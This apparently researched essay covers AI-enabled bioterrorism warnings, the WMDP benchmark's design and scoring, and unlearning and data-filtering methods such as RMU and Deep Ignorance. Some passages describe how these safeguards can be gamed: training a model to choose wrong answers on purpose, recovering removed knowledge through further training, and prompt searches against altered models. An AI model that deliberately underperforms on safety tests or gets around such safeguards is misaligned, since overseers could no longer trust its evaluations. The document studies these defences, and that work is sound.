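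Officials saw the most dramatic version of this warning in 2023, when Rocco Casagrande, a former UN weapons inspector, took a sealed container to a White House briefing on AI and pandemics. It held a dozen test tubes of ingredients that could cause a pandemic if someone assembled them properly. He said that a chatbot had given him the recipe, along with ideas about weather and targets. According to a RAND commentary, the demonstration sent security officials a powerful message. But such a demonstration cannot show whether a beginner could assemble the ingredients, which is the stage at which Aum failed.

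The bioterrorism example does only moderately well with the general public. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages, three for each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person saw fifteen sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. This forces a choice, whereas people who rate messages one by one tend to rate them all highly. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction came third, with what the researchers call modest engagement, ahead of inequality, mental health and existential risk, which came last. The weapons messages worked mainly on Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

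That result is fairly encouraging for a group like CAIS, because it suggests that weapons are an easier subject to campaign on than extinction. But the theme was broader than biology, and the method measures which message people prefer, so it can't show whether any message changed anyone's mind. Some of the researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI, though their interest was in finding out what works.

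MacKenzie reports in *Poll* that the order was different when pollsters for Americans for Responsible Innovation asked voters which AI issues the administration should address, with national security at the top.

Polls about regulation often mention bioweapons, but the example may not explain the large majorities they find. The AI Policy Institute, which polls on AI and favours oversight, surveyed 1,007 likely US voters in June 2026. The institute published the results in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) and the full wording in *AI Toplines* (2026). The table sorts seven of the survey's questions on federal oversight by support.

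| Choice offered | Wording names bioweapons | For oversight | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory guardrails or no regulation | Yes | 78% | 8% |
| Focus on safety review or on AI opportunity | Yes | 69% | 19% |
| Review like that for new drugs or a light touch | No | 68% | 20% |
| Formal review before release, for or against | No | 65% | 19% |
| Required or voluntary review | No | 65% | 22% |
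| Government-led or company-led standards | No | 62% | 24% |
| National-security testing, for or against | Yes | 59% | 23% |

Bioweapons appear in both the most popular option and the least popular one. The alternative the pollsters offered seems to matter more, since hardly anyone wants no regulation at all. The poll did not isolate the effect of the example, which would require asking two random groups the same question and mentioning bioweapons to only one. It fits the earlier finding about Trump voters in one respect, because Republicans supported national-security testing more than Democrats did, by 65% to 56%.

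The most useful evidence for campaigners may come from focus groups. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds in July and August, in which conservatives and liberals reacted to scripts about AI risk. The first script used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Amodei to argue that AI poses a catastrophic risk. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. The second script replaced the warnings with the story of the Hugging Face attack, which most participants had never heard of, and future dangers no longer seemed like scaremongering. Engagious changed other parts of the script too, so the attack may not fully explain the different reaction.

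*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, an informal survey by AI Impacts, compared arguments for AI risk. The argument that AI could produce catastrophic tools was among the more effective, while the appeal to expert opinion was the least effective.

A real incident persuades people better than a warning does, but nobody has yet carried out a biological attack with AI's help, so campaigners on biology have none to cite. This probably explains why Aum keeps coming up despite being a poor fit. Engagious advises starting with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, then telling the Hugging Face story, and only then raising catastrophic misuse. Its participants supported the proposed regulations whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so campaigners may not need the Aum example to win support for them.

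Many people have barely heard the warning. The Seismic Foundation surveyed 10,000 people in five countries in 2025, and *Survey reveals chasm between public and expert views of AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, highlights the surprising finding that the public expected AI to do more good in biosecurity and pandemic prevention than in any other area. The post sensibly suggests that respondents were thinking of help with another pandemic like COVID-19, not of engineered viruses.

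### Does it crowd out likelier harms?

Critics have long complained that warnings about extinction distract from harms already happening, such as biased systems and lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* and found that people who read doomsday warnings stayed concerned about present harms. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes Hoes on the study's sample of 10,800 people and treats the finding as one case of a general pattern in which people who worry about one AI risk tend to worry about others.

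That is good evidence about public concern, and it probably applies to bioterrorism too, though the study did not test that example. It doesn't settle the matter for legislators, who have time for only so many bills, or for nonprofits, which can build only so many tests. The effort they spend on pandemics leaves less for other work.

Other kinds of terrorism could be the leading example instead. University of Cambridge research from July 2026, described by the Financial Times, found that Boko Haram militants had used ChatGPT, Claude and other chatbots in combat operations and to design explosive devices. Such attacks are far more likely than an engineered pandemic but will kill far fewer people each time. The best argument for putting biology first is that a small chance of millions of deaths can outweigh a near certainty of dozens. That argument depends on a rough estimate of the chance,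 which neither the 2023 overview nor Hausenloy's forecast gives.

When people have no estimate of how probable a threat is, they tend to judge it by how vivid it seems. Trippenbach and colleagues describe the availability heuristic, people's habit of judging how common something is by how easily an example comes to mind, and recommend that campaigners use it. The same habit would lead an audience that has just heard about Aum to overestimate the danger.

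Publicity may also reach would-be attackers. Bleek reports that Asahara knew about American warnings of bioterrorism and, after his own programme failed, decided they were a trick to make groups like his waste their time. A group with a capable chatbot might not dismiss such warnings.

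## What does the WMDP test measure, and how was it built?

WMDP, a benchmark that CAIS and Scale AI built to compare AI models, measures how much a language model knows about subjects close to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. It doesn't measure whether the model could actually help somebody build a weapon, which is much harder to determine. Casagrande's test tubes impressed officials, but a demonstration of that kind doesn't show whether one chatbot is more dangerous than another. In March 2024, Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, told Time that various laboratories had shown AI models could be harmful, but that nobody had a benchmark for comparing them.

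CAIS criticised developers' own tests as secret and narrow, so it made WMDP a public set of short questions on many subjects. Time magazine describes the existing tests as expensive and slow. WMDP runs automatically, and anyone with a copy of a model can use it.

A later version of the Center for AI Safety paper cites the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 instead of Biden's executive order. The rest of the argument is almost unchanged, which suggests that it never depended on the order.

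### What the questions cover

WMDP has 3,668 questions, each with four options. Researchers still use this version, and *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026), a paper on unlearning, reports the same split between fields. The table also shows the scores CAIS published for three models in 2024, when the set was slightly larger. Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B are open-weight models, and GPT-4 was one of the strongest models at the time.

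| Field | Questions | Share of test | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 1,273 | 35% | 65.5% | 76.3% | 81.6% |
| Chemistry | 408 | 11% | 44.2% | 54.4% | 59.7% |
| Cybersecurity | 1,987 | 54% | 42.9% | 45.8% | 51.8% |

Random guessing would score 25%, so the raw scores in all three subjects overstate how many questions GPT-4 could answer without guessing. If a model can answer a fraction *k* of the questions and guesses the rest at random, its expected score is *s* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, which gives *k* = (*s* − 0.25)/0.75. By this formula, GPT-4 could answer about 75% of the biology questions, 46% of the chemistry questions and 36% of the cybersecurity questions without guessing. These figures are probably still too high, because a model can often rule out one or two wrong options without being able to identify the right one.

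More than half of the test's questions are about hacking. They follow the stages of a cyberattack and focus on finding weaknesses in software and writing code to exploit them.

The biology questions fall into six categories. According to the Center for AI Safety, the first release had 345 questions on viral vectors (viruses that scientists use to carry genes into cells), 281 on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens, 240 on dual-use virology and 152 on expanding access to such techniques. The remaining 502 fell into two categories: bioweapons and bioterrorism, and reverse genetics (producing or altering a virus from its genetic sequence).

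Only one of the six headings mentions weapons. The others name areas of routine, legitimate research, so a model with a high biology score may simply be good at virology. CAIS argues that a developer could remove knowledge of past bioweapons programmes from a model without much harm to general biology or to work on countermeasures, but that this would be much harder with viral vectors, which are a standard tool of gene therapy.

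### How the experts wrote and checked the questions

CAIS and Scale AI put together a group of academics, technical consultants and companies for the work, which went roughly as follows:

1. Threat models. Before anyone wrote a question, specialists in each field described how a model's knowledge could help someone carry out an attack. These descriptions determined which subjects the test would cover.
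2. Writing. The specialists wrote questions about what an attacker would need to know, but kept away from the most dangerous details.
3. Checking. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #32*.
4. Removing sensitive questions. Experts flagged anything they thought unsafe to publish, and CAIS dropped every flagged question at once. Most of the worries were about biology and chemistry, so two further specialists reviewed each question in those fields.
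5. Export control. With advice from outside lawyers, CAIS assessed the set against two bodies of US rules. One governs exports of arms, and the other governs goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. Technical information can fall under either.

Time reports that CAIS and Scale AI paid the experts $200,000. The first release had 4,157 questions, so that comes to about $48 each. This isn't much for one specialist to write a question and several others to review it, though some contributors were presumably already paid by an employer. Anjali Gopal of SecureBio, who co-wrote the paper, says a lot of the effort went into finding questions that would test for dangerous knowledge and could still be published.

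The safety review was strict, since a single objection was enough to remove a question. But the experts had no common definition of sensitivity and relied on their own ideas of the risk, so another group of reviewers might have removed different questions.

The review was worse at catching questions that were too harmless. In April 2024, seven weeks after the release, CAIS removed some biology questions because they had too little potential for misuse. It thanked people at Google DeepMind and OpenAI for pointing this out, according to a copy of the project's notes on Ecosyste.ms. CAIS also corrected formatting errors and dropped some cybersecurity questions that were too long to run efficiently. The biology part shrank by about a sixth, from 1,520 questions to 1,273, and these changes brought the whole test to its present size. Scores from the first weeks are therefore not strictly comparable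 with later ones.

### Why the test uses a proxy

A public test that asked models directly how to make a weapon would itself be a manual, because someone would have to write down the questions and the right answers. Gopal told Time that in biosecurity, even pointing people to the biggest threat can make the problem worse.

WMDP therefore tests knowledge that is close to the dangerous knowledge. The Center for AI Safety describes this proxy information as correlated with hazardous knowledge, adjacent to it or a component of it. The newsletter also lists precursors, which a person would have to learn first. A test for counterfeiters could work the same way, with questions about how mills make banknote paper, how printers produce share certificates, or how one security feature works. A person who knew none of the answers would be unlikely to succeed at forgery, though someone who knew them all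 might never have tried it.

CAIS sorts knowledge into three colours. Green is ordinary knowledge that a model should keep, red is hazardous knowledge, and yellow is the knowledge in between. WMDP consists of yellow questions, and CAIS hopes that a model's answers to them indicate how much red knowledge it has.

The further a question is from the dangerous knowledge, the safer it is to publish, but the less it reveals about whether a model has that knowledge. CAIS withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive, about one for every 12 in the first release, and then removed others as too innocuous.

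### What a score means

CAIS and Scale AI draw firmer conclusions from low scores than from high ones. Wang told Time that a sufficiently low score means a system is "very likely" safe, but a high score doesn't necessarily mean it is dangerous. Their reasoning is that an attacker needs knowledge but also needs other things.

A high score does not prove that a model is dangerous. A model can pick the correct option because it memorised a sentence from a textbook, which doesn't show that it could guide a beginner through weeks of laboratory work. CAIS concedes that multiple-choice questions may also miss dangers that appear only when a model works through a whole task. Time pointed out that GPT-4 had scored 82% in biology, although research at that point suggested it helped would-be bioterrorists no more than the internet did. CAIS therefore suggests that biosecurity experts examine any model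 that scores above some threshold, much as a positive medical screening result leads to a more careful test.

A low WMDP score is reassuring only about the subjects it covers, so a model could do badly and still know a lot about anthrax, which gets little space in the test. WMDP also tests what a model knows without looking anything up, so a low score is less reassuring for a model that can search the web and read papers.

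A model might also contain information that its answers don't reveal. Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Time that it was easy to test whether a model could respond to questions, but she doubted that this would show whether the information had really gone. WMDP's scoring method deals with part of this problem. The software gives an open-weight model a question with four options and counts as its answer the letter to which the model assigns the highest probability. The model can't write a refusal, so training it to decline dangerous requests won't by itself lower its score. But someone could train a model to choose wrong letters on weapons-related subjects while leaving the knowledge in place. Because of this possibility, CAIS examined the internal workings of its own altered models as well as their answers.

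A more basic objection is that knowledge may not be what stops people. If the real bottleneck is obtaining materials and equipment, a test of knowledge measures the wrong thing. The Center for AI Safety gives three replies in the paper's appendix:

- The bottleneck may not last, because automated laboratories, contract research firms and amateur biology are making equipment easier to use without owning it.
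- Some knowledge helps people get past the obstacles to obtaining materials.
- Knowing about a worse agent increases the expected damage even if the other obstacles remain as they are.

The point about obtaining materials seems to me the strongest—

because it means that knowledge and materials aren't separate barriers. The prediction about automation may turn out to be right, but in 2024 it was only a prediction. The argument about worse agents follows from simple arithmetic, since expected damage is the chance of success multiplied by the harm. If other obstacles stop 99 attempts in 100, the one that gets through still does more harm with a worse agent. Together the replies give good reasons to test knowledge. They do not say how much of the danger depends on it, so nobody can convert a WMDP score into a probability of attack.

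### The check against more dangerous questions

CAIS could use the 122 withheld biology questions to check whether the public questions are a good proxy for hazardous knowledge. If they are, removing knowledge of the public questions' subjects from a model should also remove its ability to answer the withheld questions.

CAIS used the private set to test models it had already altered with RMU, its unlearning method, without using the private questions. The models' performance fell on both the private and public questions, and CAIS concluded that WMDP is a reasonable proxy for especially hazardous biology.

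This evidence is useful but weaker than it looks, because the unlearning removed much more than hazardous knowledge. The first version of the method also cut Zephyr-7B's score on an ordinary virology test from 52.4% to 22.9%, which is no better than guessing. A model that has lost introductory virology will fail advanced questions about dangerous viruses. The result therefore shows only that the public and private questions both depend on virology, not that the public questions test hazardous knowledge specifically.

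The private set is also small, at 122 questions. A model guessing at random will usually score between 17% and 33% on it, so the check could easily miss a little surviving knowledge. The same project produced both sets, so they may share the same gaps.

Researchers could check this more directly by giving both sets to many unmodified models and seeing whether the public score predicts the private one better than a general biology score does. If it did, WMDP would be measuring something more specific than skill at biology.

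### The chemistry questions

The chemistry part covers explosives as well as chemical weapons. In its threat model, an attacker obtains materials, makes the weapon, purifies and checks it, transports it unnoticed and uses it. The questions fall into eight categories: general knowledge, synthesis, sourcing, purification, analysis, deployment, avoiding detection and miscellaneous.

The eight chemistry headings cover more stages of an attack than the biology headings do, because two concern what happens after the laboratory work. Including those two makes sense given how poorly Aum Shinrikyo released its sarin.

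CAIS also emphasises that chemistry is much harder outside a proper laboratory. An attacker could not rely on the big chemical suppliers and would struggle with any process that needs careful control of temperature or air. Several headings therefore specifically cover working without regulated facilities. A professional chemist has little reason to know such things, so these questions may separate dangerous knowledge from ordinary expertise better than the biology questions do.

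The chemistry part has fewer than a third as many questions as the biology part. In its paper, CAIS explains the project's purpose by citing catastrophic pandemics and cyberattacks on infrastructure. A chemical attack is unlikely to do damage on that scale, though CAIS does not explicitly say that chemistry matters less. The small number of questions makes the chemistry scores less precise. A different set of about 400 questions on the same subjects could easily move a score by nearly five points, compared with about two for GPT-4's biology score. GPT-4's 5.3-point lead over Yi-34B in chemistry may therefore mean little.

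CAIS used the chemistry questions only for measurement. It did not try to remove chemical knowledge from its models because, according to the paper, the benefits might not outweigh the damage to a model's general abilities. Time gives two reasons for this: dangerous knowledge overlaps with ordinary knowledge much more in chemistry than in biology or cybersecurity, and the potential harm is smaller. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* adds that a model may combine harmless-looking pieces of information for a harmful purpose. Removing all of those pieces would also remove a lot of useful chemistry.

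The caution was sensible, but the 122 private questions were all about biology, so they provide no evidence that the chemistry questions are a good proxy. This matters because chemistry is the part of the test closest to known misuse, such as Boko Haram's use of chatbots to design explosive devices.

### Should CAIS have published it?

An information hazard is true information that can cause harm when it spreads. WMDP could be one even if each question is harmless, because more than a thousand of them together show what a group of specialists thinks an attacker should know. A person with bad intentions often doesn't know where to start, and a well-organised list of subjects could save them time. CAIS admits in the paper that the test "may inadvertently serve as a roadmap for malicious use".

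CAIS and SecureBio published the questions but withheld the collection of biology papers that researchers use to test unlearning, apparently because they thought that collecting public information could be risky in itself. Applicants had to give their institutions and the names of their collaborators, and agree not to pass the collection on, according to the request form, *Access to CAIS & SecureBio WMDP-Bio Unlearning Forget Corpora*. The papers came from PubMed, where anyone could already find them one at a time, but the collection saves people the search. It has about 24,500 entries, according to CAIS's *WMDP Benchmark* page.

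That precaution is hard to fully reconcile with publishing the questions, because a question and its answer also reveal a subject that experts consider relevant. The difference is mainly one of degree, since a multiple-choice question contains one fact, while a scientific paper may contain a method.

The first argument for publishing WMDP is that people without access to private tests can use it. They include the unlearning researchers CAIS had in mind and small companies that are about to release an open-weight model but employ no virologists. Wang hoped that all developers of open models would run WMDP and feel some pressure to reduce the risks. CAIS also wanted it to inform official guidance, such as the risk-management framework of the US standards agency NIST. A public test also lets outsiders check a developer's claims, which they can't do when the developer writes the questions, marks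 the answers and reports the result.

Publishing the questions also lets outsiders check them. Within weeks, people at Google DeepMind and OpenAI found weak biology questions that several rounds of expert review had missed. Those questions might well have stayed in the test if CAIS had kept it private.

A private test that asks directly about weapons also carries a risk, because someone could leak or steal its dangerous questions and answers. CAIS made this argument about the material for unlearning, and it applies equally to tests. WMDP's public questions avoid this risk, although its 122 private ones carry it on a small scale.

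Publishing the WMDP test makes it easier to game. The questions and answers can end up in a model's training data, and the model may then score well because it has seen them. A developer who wants a low score can also train a model specifically to fail these questions. Both problems make the test a poor basis for rules that reward a particular score, though it can still be useful to an honest researcher.

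On balance, publication looks justified. The reviewers removed anything that one of them thought sensitive, much of the biology came from published papers, and researchers gained a common measure they had lacked. But publication was also irreversible. CAIS could correct its own copies in April 2024, but it could not recall the ones people had already downloaded. That would have mattered a great deal if the mistake had been a dangerous question that the reviewers missed, rather than a harmless one.

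## Can dangerous knowledge be removed from a model?

CAIS published the WMDP benchmark together with a method for lowering a model's score on it. The method is a form of unlearning, which is applied to a model after it has been trained. The main alternative is to filter hazardous text out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Both work to a degree. Unlearning is quick and takes little computing power, but CAIS's method also removed a lot of harmless virology knowledge. The effects of filtering last longer, but a filtered model can still use dangerous text that somebody gives it later.

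In 2024 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) preferred unlearning, which removes knowledge from a trained model, to filtering the training data. It pointed out that most people who use a model have no say in what it is trained on, and that further training could restore filtered information. A developer also has to filter the data before an expensive training run, but can apply unlearning afterward.

### How RMU works

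CAIS's method is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, through a series of layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers for every token, called activations, which the next layer takes as input. RMU retrains the model so that hazardous text produces activations that later layers can't use, while ordinary text produces nearly the same activations as before.

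Two formulas, called losses, measure how far the model is from that goal. The forget loss covers hazardous text:

*F* = E[ (1/*n*) Σ ‖*h*(*t*) − *c* · **u**‖² ]

- *t* is a token in a hazardous passage, and *n* is the number of tokens in that passage.
- *h*(*t*) is the list of activations for the token at one chosen layer of the altered model.
- **u** is a random direction. The software picks each of its numbers at random between 0 and 1, scales the list to a length of 1 and then keeps it fixed.
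- *c* is a number that sets how far along that direction the target lies.
- ‖…‖² is the squared distance between the activations and the target. Σ adds these up over the passage, and E averages over hazardous passages.

*F* reaches zero only if every token in every hazardous passage produces the same activations, *c* · **u**, which carry no information about the text.

The retain loss covers ordinary text:

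*R* = E[ (1/*m*) Σ ‖*h*(*t*) − *h*₀(*t*)‖² ]

The tokens now come from ordinary passages, each *m* tokens long, and E averages over those passages. *h*₀(*t*) is the list of activations the original model produces for the same token at the same layer. *R* is zero when the altered model processes ordinary text exactly as the original did.

Training then adjusts the model to make a weighted sum of the two as small as possible:

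*L* = *F* + *α* · *R*

*L* is the total loss, and the weight *α* sets how much the retain loss counts. CAIS set *α* to 1,200 for Zephyr-7B, so a given squared error on ordinary text added 1,200 times as much to *L* as the same error on hazardous text. At the start, the altered model is identical to the original and *R* is zero, so the first adjustments only disrupt the model's handling of hazardous text. Once they begin to affect its handling of ordinary text, *R* grows, and later adjustments also move the model back toward the original on that text.

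An earlier version of the method pushed the activations in a direction that was supposed to represent a novice. Further experiments showed that the direction hardly mattered, and that the method worked because it made the activations too large for later layers to process. CAIS therefore simplified the method by using a random direction.

RMU changes very little of the model. CAIS measured the losses at one fairly early layer and adjusted only that layer and the two before it. Within those layers, it changed only the multilayer perceptrons, because it believed they store the model's knowledge.

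| Model | Layers changed | *c* | *α* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 5 to 7 | 6.5 | 1,200 |
| Yi-34B | 13 to 15 | 300 | 350 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 5 to 7 | 300 | 1,600 |

The hazardous biology text was the restricted collection of PubMed papers. For cybersecurity, CAIS collected passages from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It had another language model rate each passage from 0 to 10 for offensive technical detail and kept those that scored at least 9. Training alternated between the two subjects. CAIS never trained on the WMDP questions themselves, which makes a fall in the scores more meaningful, although the biology text did include the papers the questions were drawn from.

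The ordinary text was WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. CAIS had also gathered harmless biology papers for this purpose but got better results without them. When the ordinary text was too similar to the hazardous text, the model tended to relearn the hazardous knowledge.

### What the 2024 experiments found

CAIS applied RMU to three open-weight models. The table shows their scores, in per cent, before and after unlearning. The WMDP scores use the corrected set of questions, and the last two columns show scores on parts of MMLU, a general-knowledge test.

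| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | All of MMLU | College biology | Virology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 68.1 → 63.2 | 52.4 → 25.9 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 57.2 → 22.3 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 82.6 → 81.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |

Guessing gives 25%, so the useful comparison is between scores above that level. Zephyr began 38.7 points above chance in WMDP biology and lost 32.5 of them:

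(63.7 − 31.2) / (63.7 − 25) = 32.5 / 38.7 ≈ 0.84

Zephyr lost about 84% of its above-chance score, Yi 89%, and Mixtral 82%. On MMLU as a whole, Zephyr lost only 3% of its above-chance score. Its chemistry score on WMDP, which CAIS was not trying to reduce, stayed at 45.8%.

Three older unlearning methods did much worse on Zephyr. The best of them for biology, SCRUB, left the WMDP score at 43.8%, cut MMLU to 51.2% and ruined the model's ability to hold a conversation. SCRUB and one of the others were not especially strong baselines, because researchers had designed them for image classifiers.

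Unlearning may have produced part of the 84% by disrupting test-taking shortcuts rather than removing knowledge of biology. EleutherAI later found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on the WMDP biology questions, so Zephyr's original 63.7% may have come partly from such shortcuts.

CAIS also looked for knowledge that the altered models had but did not show. It trained a simple classifier to pick the right answer from a model's activations, but it did only slightly better than chance. CAIS then ran an automated search for wording that would make Yi answer one biology prompt and one cybersecurity prompt. The search succeeded within 50 steps on the original model, but the altered one still produced gibberish after 2,500. Two prompts are too few to prove much, and CAIS admits that a method which changes only three layers "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

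### The harmless knowledge that went too

The virology column of the table shows the main drawback of unlearning, which is that it also removes ordinary knowledge. These are introductory questions of the kind a medical student might face, and after unlearning, Zephyr and Yi did no better on them than guessing. Zephyr lost 97% of its above-chance score on these questions, compared with 84% on the knowledge CAIS was trying to remove. Mixtral lost the least, at 63%. Cybersecurity had the same problem. Yi's score on MMLU's computer security questions fell from 84% to 46%.

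This is hard to see in the overall MMLU score because virology is only one of its 57 subjects. College biology scores fell much less, which suggests that RMU distinguishes hazardous virology from other biology much better than from the rest of virology. The choice of ordinary text probably explains much of this difference, because the retain loss protects only what appears in that text, and an assortment of Wikipedia articles contains little virology.

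CAIS found similar damage when it used RMU on subjects that have nothing to do with weapons. It tried to make Zephyr forget law while keeping jurisprudence, the theory of law. The law score fell from 56.7% to 27.8%, but the jurisprudence score also fell, from 71.3% to 37.0%. Removing economics did less damage to econometrics, which lost only about four points. The damage seems to depend on how closely the unwanted knowledge is related to the knowledge being kept. That is a problem for biology, where vaccine research and weapons research have so much in common.

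### Full access for vetted researchers

To address this drawback, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) proposes giving different people different versions of the model. Ordinary users would get the altered model through the developer's servers. Virologists, security professionals and people who test models for danger could apply to use the original. As a precedent, CAIS cites OpenAI, which had already given testers versions of GPT-4 with fewer safeguards.

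The arrangement suits RMU because the developer has both the original and the unlearned model anyway. Unlearning also need not be very precise if the people who need the lost knowledge can get access to the original. But the developer has to check who its customers are and what they want, as banks do, and CAIS doesn't say how to judge an applicant's intentions. A professor of virology could presumably get approval, but a first-year student probably couldn't and would have to use a model that fails the introductory questions.

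Vetting users works only while the developer controls the model. CAIS designed RMU for companies that host models on their own servers, and says the method does not solve the problem for models that anyone can download. EleutherAI reviews later studies showing that people could often recover knowledge that unlearning had appeared to remove.

### Filtering the text before training

In 2025, EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* project tested whether a model that had never learned the dangerous material would be harder to tamper with. Kyle O'Brien of EleutherAI and Stephen Casper of the UK AI Security Institute led the work, which was later accepted at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference.

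The filter had two stages:

1. A list of blocked terms. A language model extracted key terms from the PubMed papers that CAIS had used for unlearning. Software then searched every training document for them. More than 91% of documents contained too few blocked terms to count and went straight through.
2. A classifier. A small language model, which the team had trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, read the rest and estimated whether each one really contained hazardous biology or just used some of the same words.

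Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training. The team then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. The main phase used 500 billion tokens, and a final phase with more scientific and instructional text used 50 billion. One model got unfiltered data. For the strong filter, the team skipped the classifier and discarded every document that the blocked terms had caught, which was 8.42% of documents in the main phase and 9.36% in the final one. The weak filter used the classifier in the final phase and removed 4.96% of documents there. The team replaced them with harmless scientific documents to keep the amount of science in the training data similar.

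That is a much larger share than Soice and colleagues had expected. They thought removing less than 1% of PubMed would be enough, even though PubMed consists entirely of biomedical papers and this was mostly general web text. The comparison is a little unfair, because EleutherAI chose to err on the side of removing too much and expects better classifiers to reduce the loss.

The team did not trust the ordinary WMDP score because of what it had learned about long answers. It dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. It also made a harder version of 1,076 questions in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models scored at about chance on the harder version, and better than chance but clearly worse than the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice version. The team found no loss of general knowledge.

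How long the ignorance lasts matters more for open-weight models. The filtered models still resisted learning hazardous biology when the researchers trained them on text about it for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. According to EleutherAI, they were more than ten times as resistant as models with the best safeguards that developers add after training. Further training on Wikipedia articles did not bring the knowledge back either.

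The blocked terms, the test questions and the text for further training all came from the same CAIS and SecureBio project, so the filter was unusually well suited to the test. A developer worried about an uncatalogued danger would have no such collection to start from. But the further training used the sort of text that the filter had removed, which made it a fairly demanding test of durability.

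EleutherAI concedes that 10,000 steps is not many, and that anyone able to run a few hundred could run several thousand more at little extra cost. It hopes that finding good text will be the real obstacle, and cites what WMDP cost to make. That comparison probably overstates the difficulty, because much of the money was spent on writing and checking questions. Text about real weapons would be harder to assemble than a collection of published papers, but nobody has measured how much harder, or how much text would be needed.

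### What a filtered model can still do

Filtering the training data keeps a model from learning dangerous information, but the model can still use that information if it appears in the prompt. To test this, the researchers wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. They would presumably also do well if they could search the web, as most chatbots now can.

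EleutherAI replies in a footnote that if a model can find the information by searching, so can its user, and the model adds little. Sceptics make the same argument about search engines. As Jasper Götting replied to them, a model that puts the information together still saves a beginner a long search.

Adding circuit breaking helps. This method is applied after training and, somewhat like RMU, scrambles the model's processing of harmful text. Filtered models with circuit breaking mostly failed to answer even when given the abstract. The methods complement each other because filtering limits the knowledge stored in the model, while circuit breaking limits its use of harmful text in the prompt. But no combination withstood further training and supplied text at the same time.

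A model's ability to read can also be useful to a company that keeps the model on its own servers. The company could train a single model on filtered data and connect it to a database of the missing material only when approved scientists use it. That would achieve much the same as CAIS's two versions.

The team tried to go further than withholding knowledge by teaching models false biology. It had Claude rewrite the hazardous papers with errors and added the results to the training data. This failed, and often raised the models' scores. The researchers suspect that even wrong text about biology made the models more familiar with the subject and better at guessing.

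Filtering also seems to work for facts but not for behaviour. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to prompt into misbehaving. EleutherAI suggests that a precise fact comes from a few documents, so a model that wasn't trained on them can't produce it, whereas rudeness or a willingness to help with a crime needs no special knowledge. This explanation is speculative, though it fits the results so far.

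The project's two leaders have described it differently. In a statement from the University of Oxford, Casper said that removing the knowledge from the start left the model with "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities". That claim is too strong, because the model could use the same knowledge as soon as somebody supplied it. O'Brien's view is closer to the experimental results. He has written that filtering alone is not enough for open-weight models and that he worries companies are treating it as a robust solution. He thinks aggressive filtering may work for a while but will fail as models improve.

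### More precise and more durable methods

Anthropic's own experiment had a much smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models with and without text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Co-author Anjali Gopal also worked on WMDP. Filtering reduced the WMDP score from 33.7% to 30.8%, removing a third of its margin above chance, with no significant drop in performance on harmless science, code or prose. After correcting for guesses, even the unfiltered model could answer only about 12% of the questions, compared with about 8% for the filtered model.

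Chen and colleagues also show that it is hard to say what counts as harmful. They tested six ways of spotting dangerous documents on examples written by a language model, and a large model given written instructions did best. When they added that model as a second check on real training data, the filtering stopped working and the WMDP score rose slightly. The model-written examples apparently did not represent real documents well.

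A mostly harmless document may contain a few dangerous sentences, so discarding whole documents can remove too much good text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) therefore looks at filtering individual tokens. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) leaves the text in. Its method, SGTM, steers what the model learns from hazardous text into a reserved set of parameters and sets those to zero after training. In a test on removing biology knowledge from a model trained on Wikipedia, SGTM removed more of it than filtering did for the same loss of other knowledge. It also coped better with mislabelled documents, which are inevitable in a dataset of billions.

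Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a later version, developed with the company AE Studio, that has several removable compartments. Each layer gets extra neurons for each sensitive subject. Training on virology changes only the virology neurons, which the developer can later delete or keep. With four subjects, one training run gives 2⁴ = 16 possible models, so a vetted laboratory could get a model with virology knowledge but without cybersecurity knowledge. The method matched filtering at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. It also resisted further training about as well as filtering did.

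This would make CAIS's idea of vetted access much more practical. But the researchers measured how well the models predicted the next word and did not test them on real tasks. Anthropic also acknowledges that some dual-use knowledge may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate, which was the problem RMU had with virology.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to make the removal harder to reverse. In *DETER*, they filtered the training data and also periodically trained the model to get worse at the unwanted subject, using ordinary medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. To catch up with an unfiltered model, a 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as much medical text as one trained with filtering alone. If that holds for larger models, it would strengthen EleutherAI's hope that finding enough text will be the obstacle to restoring dangerous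 knowledge.

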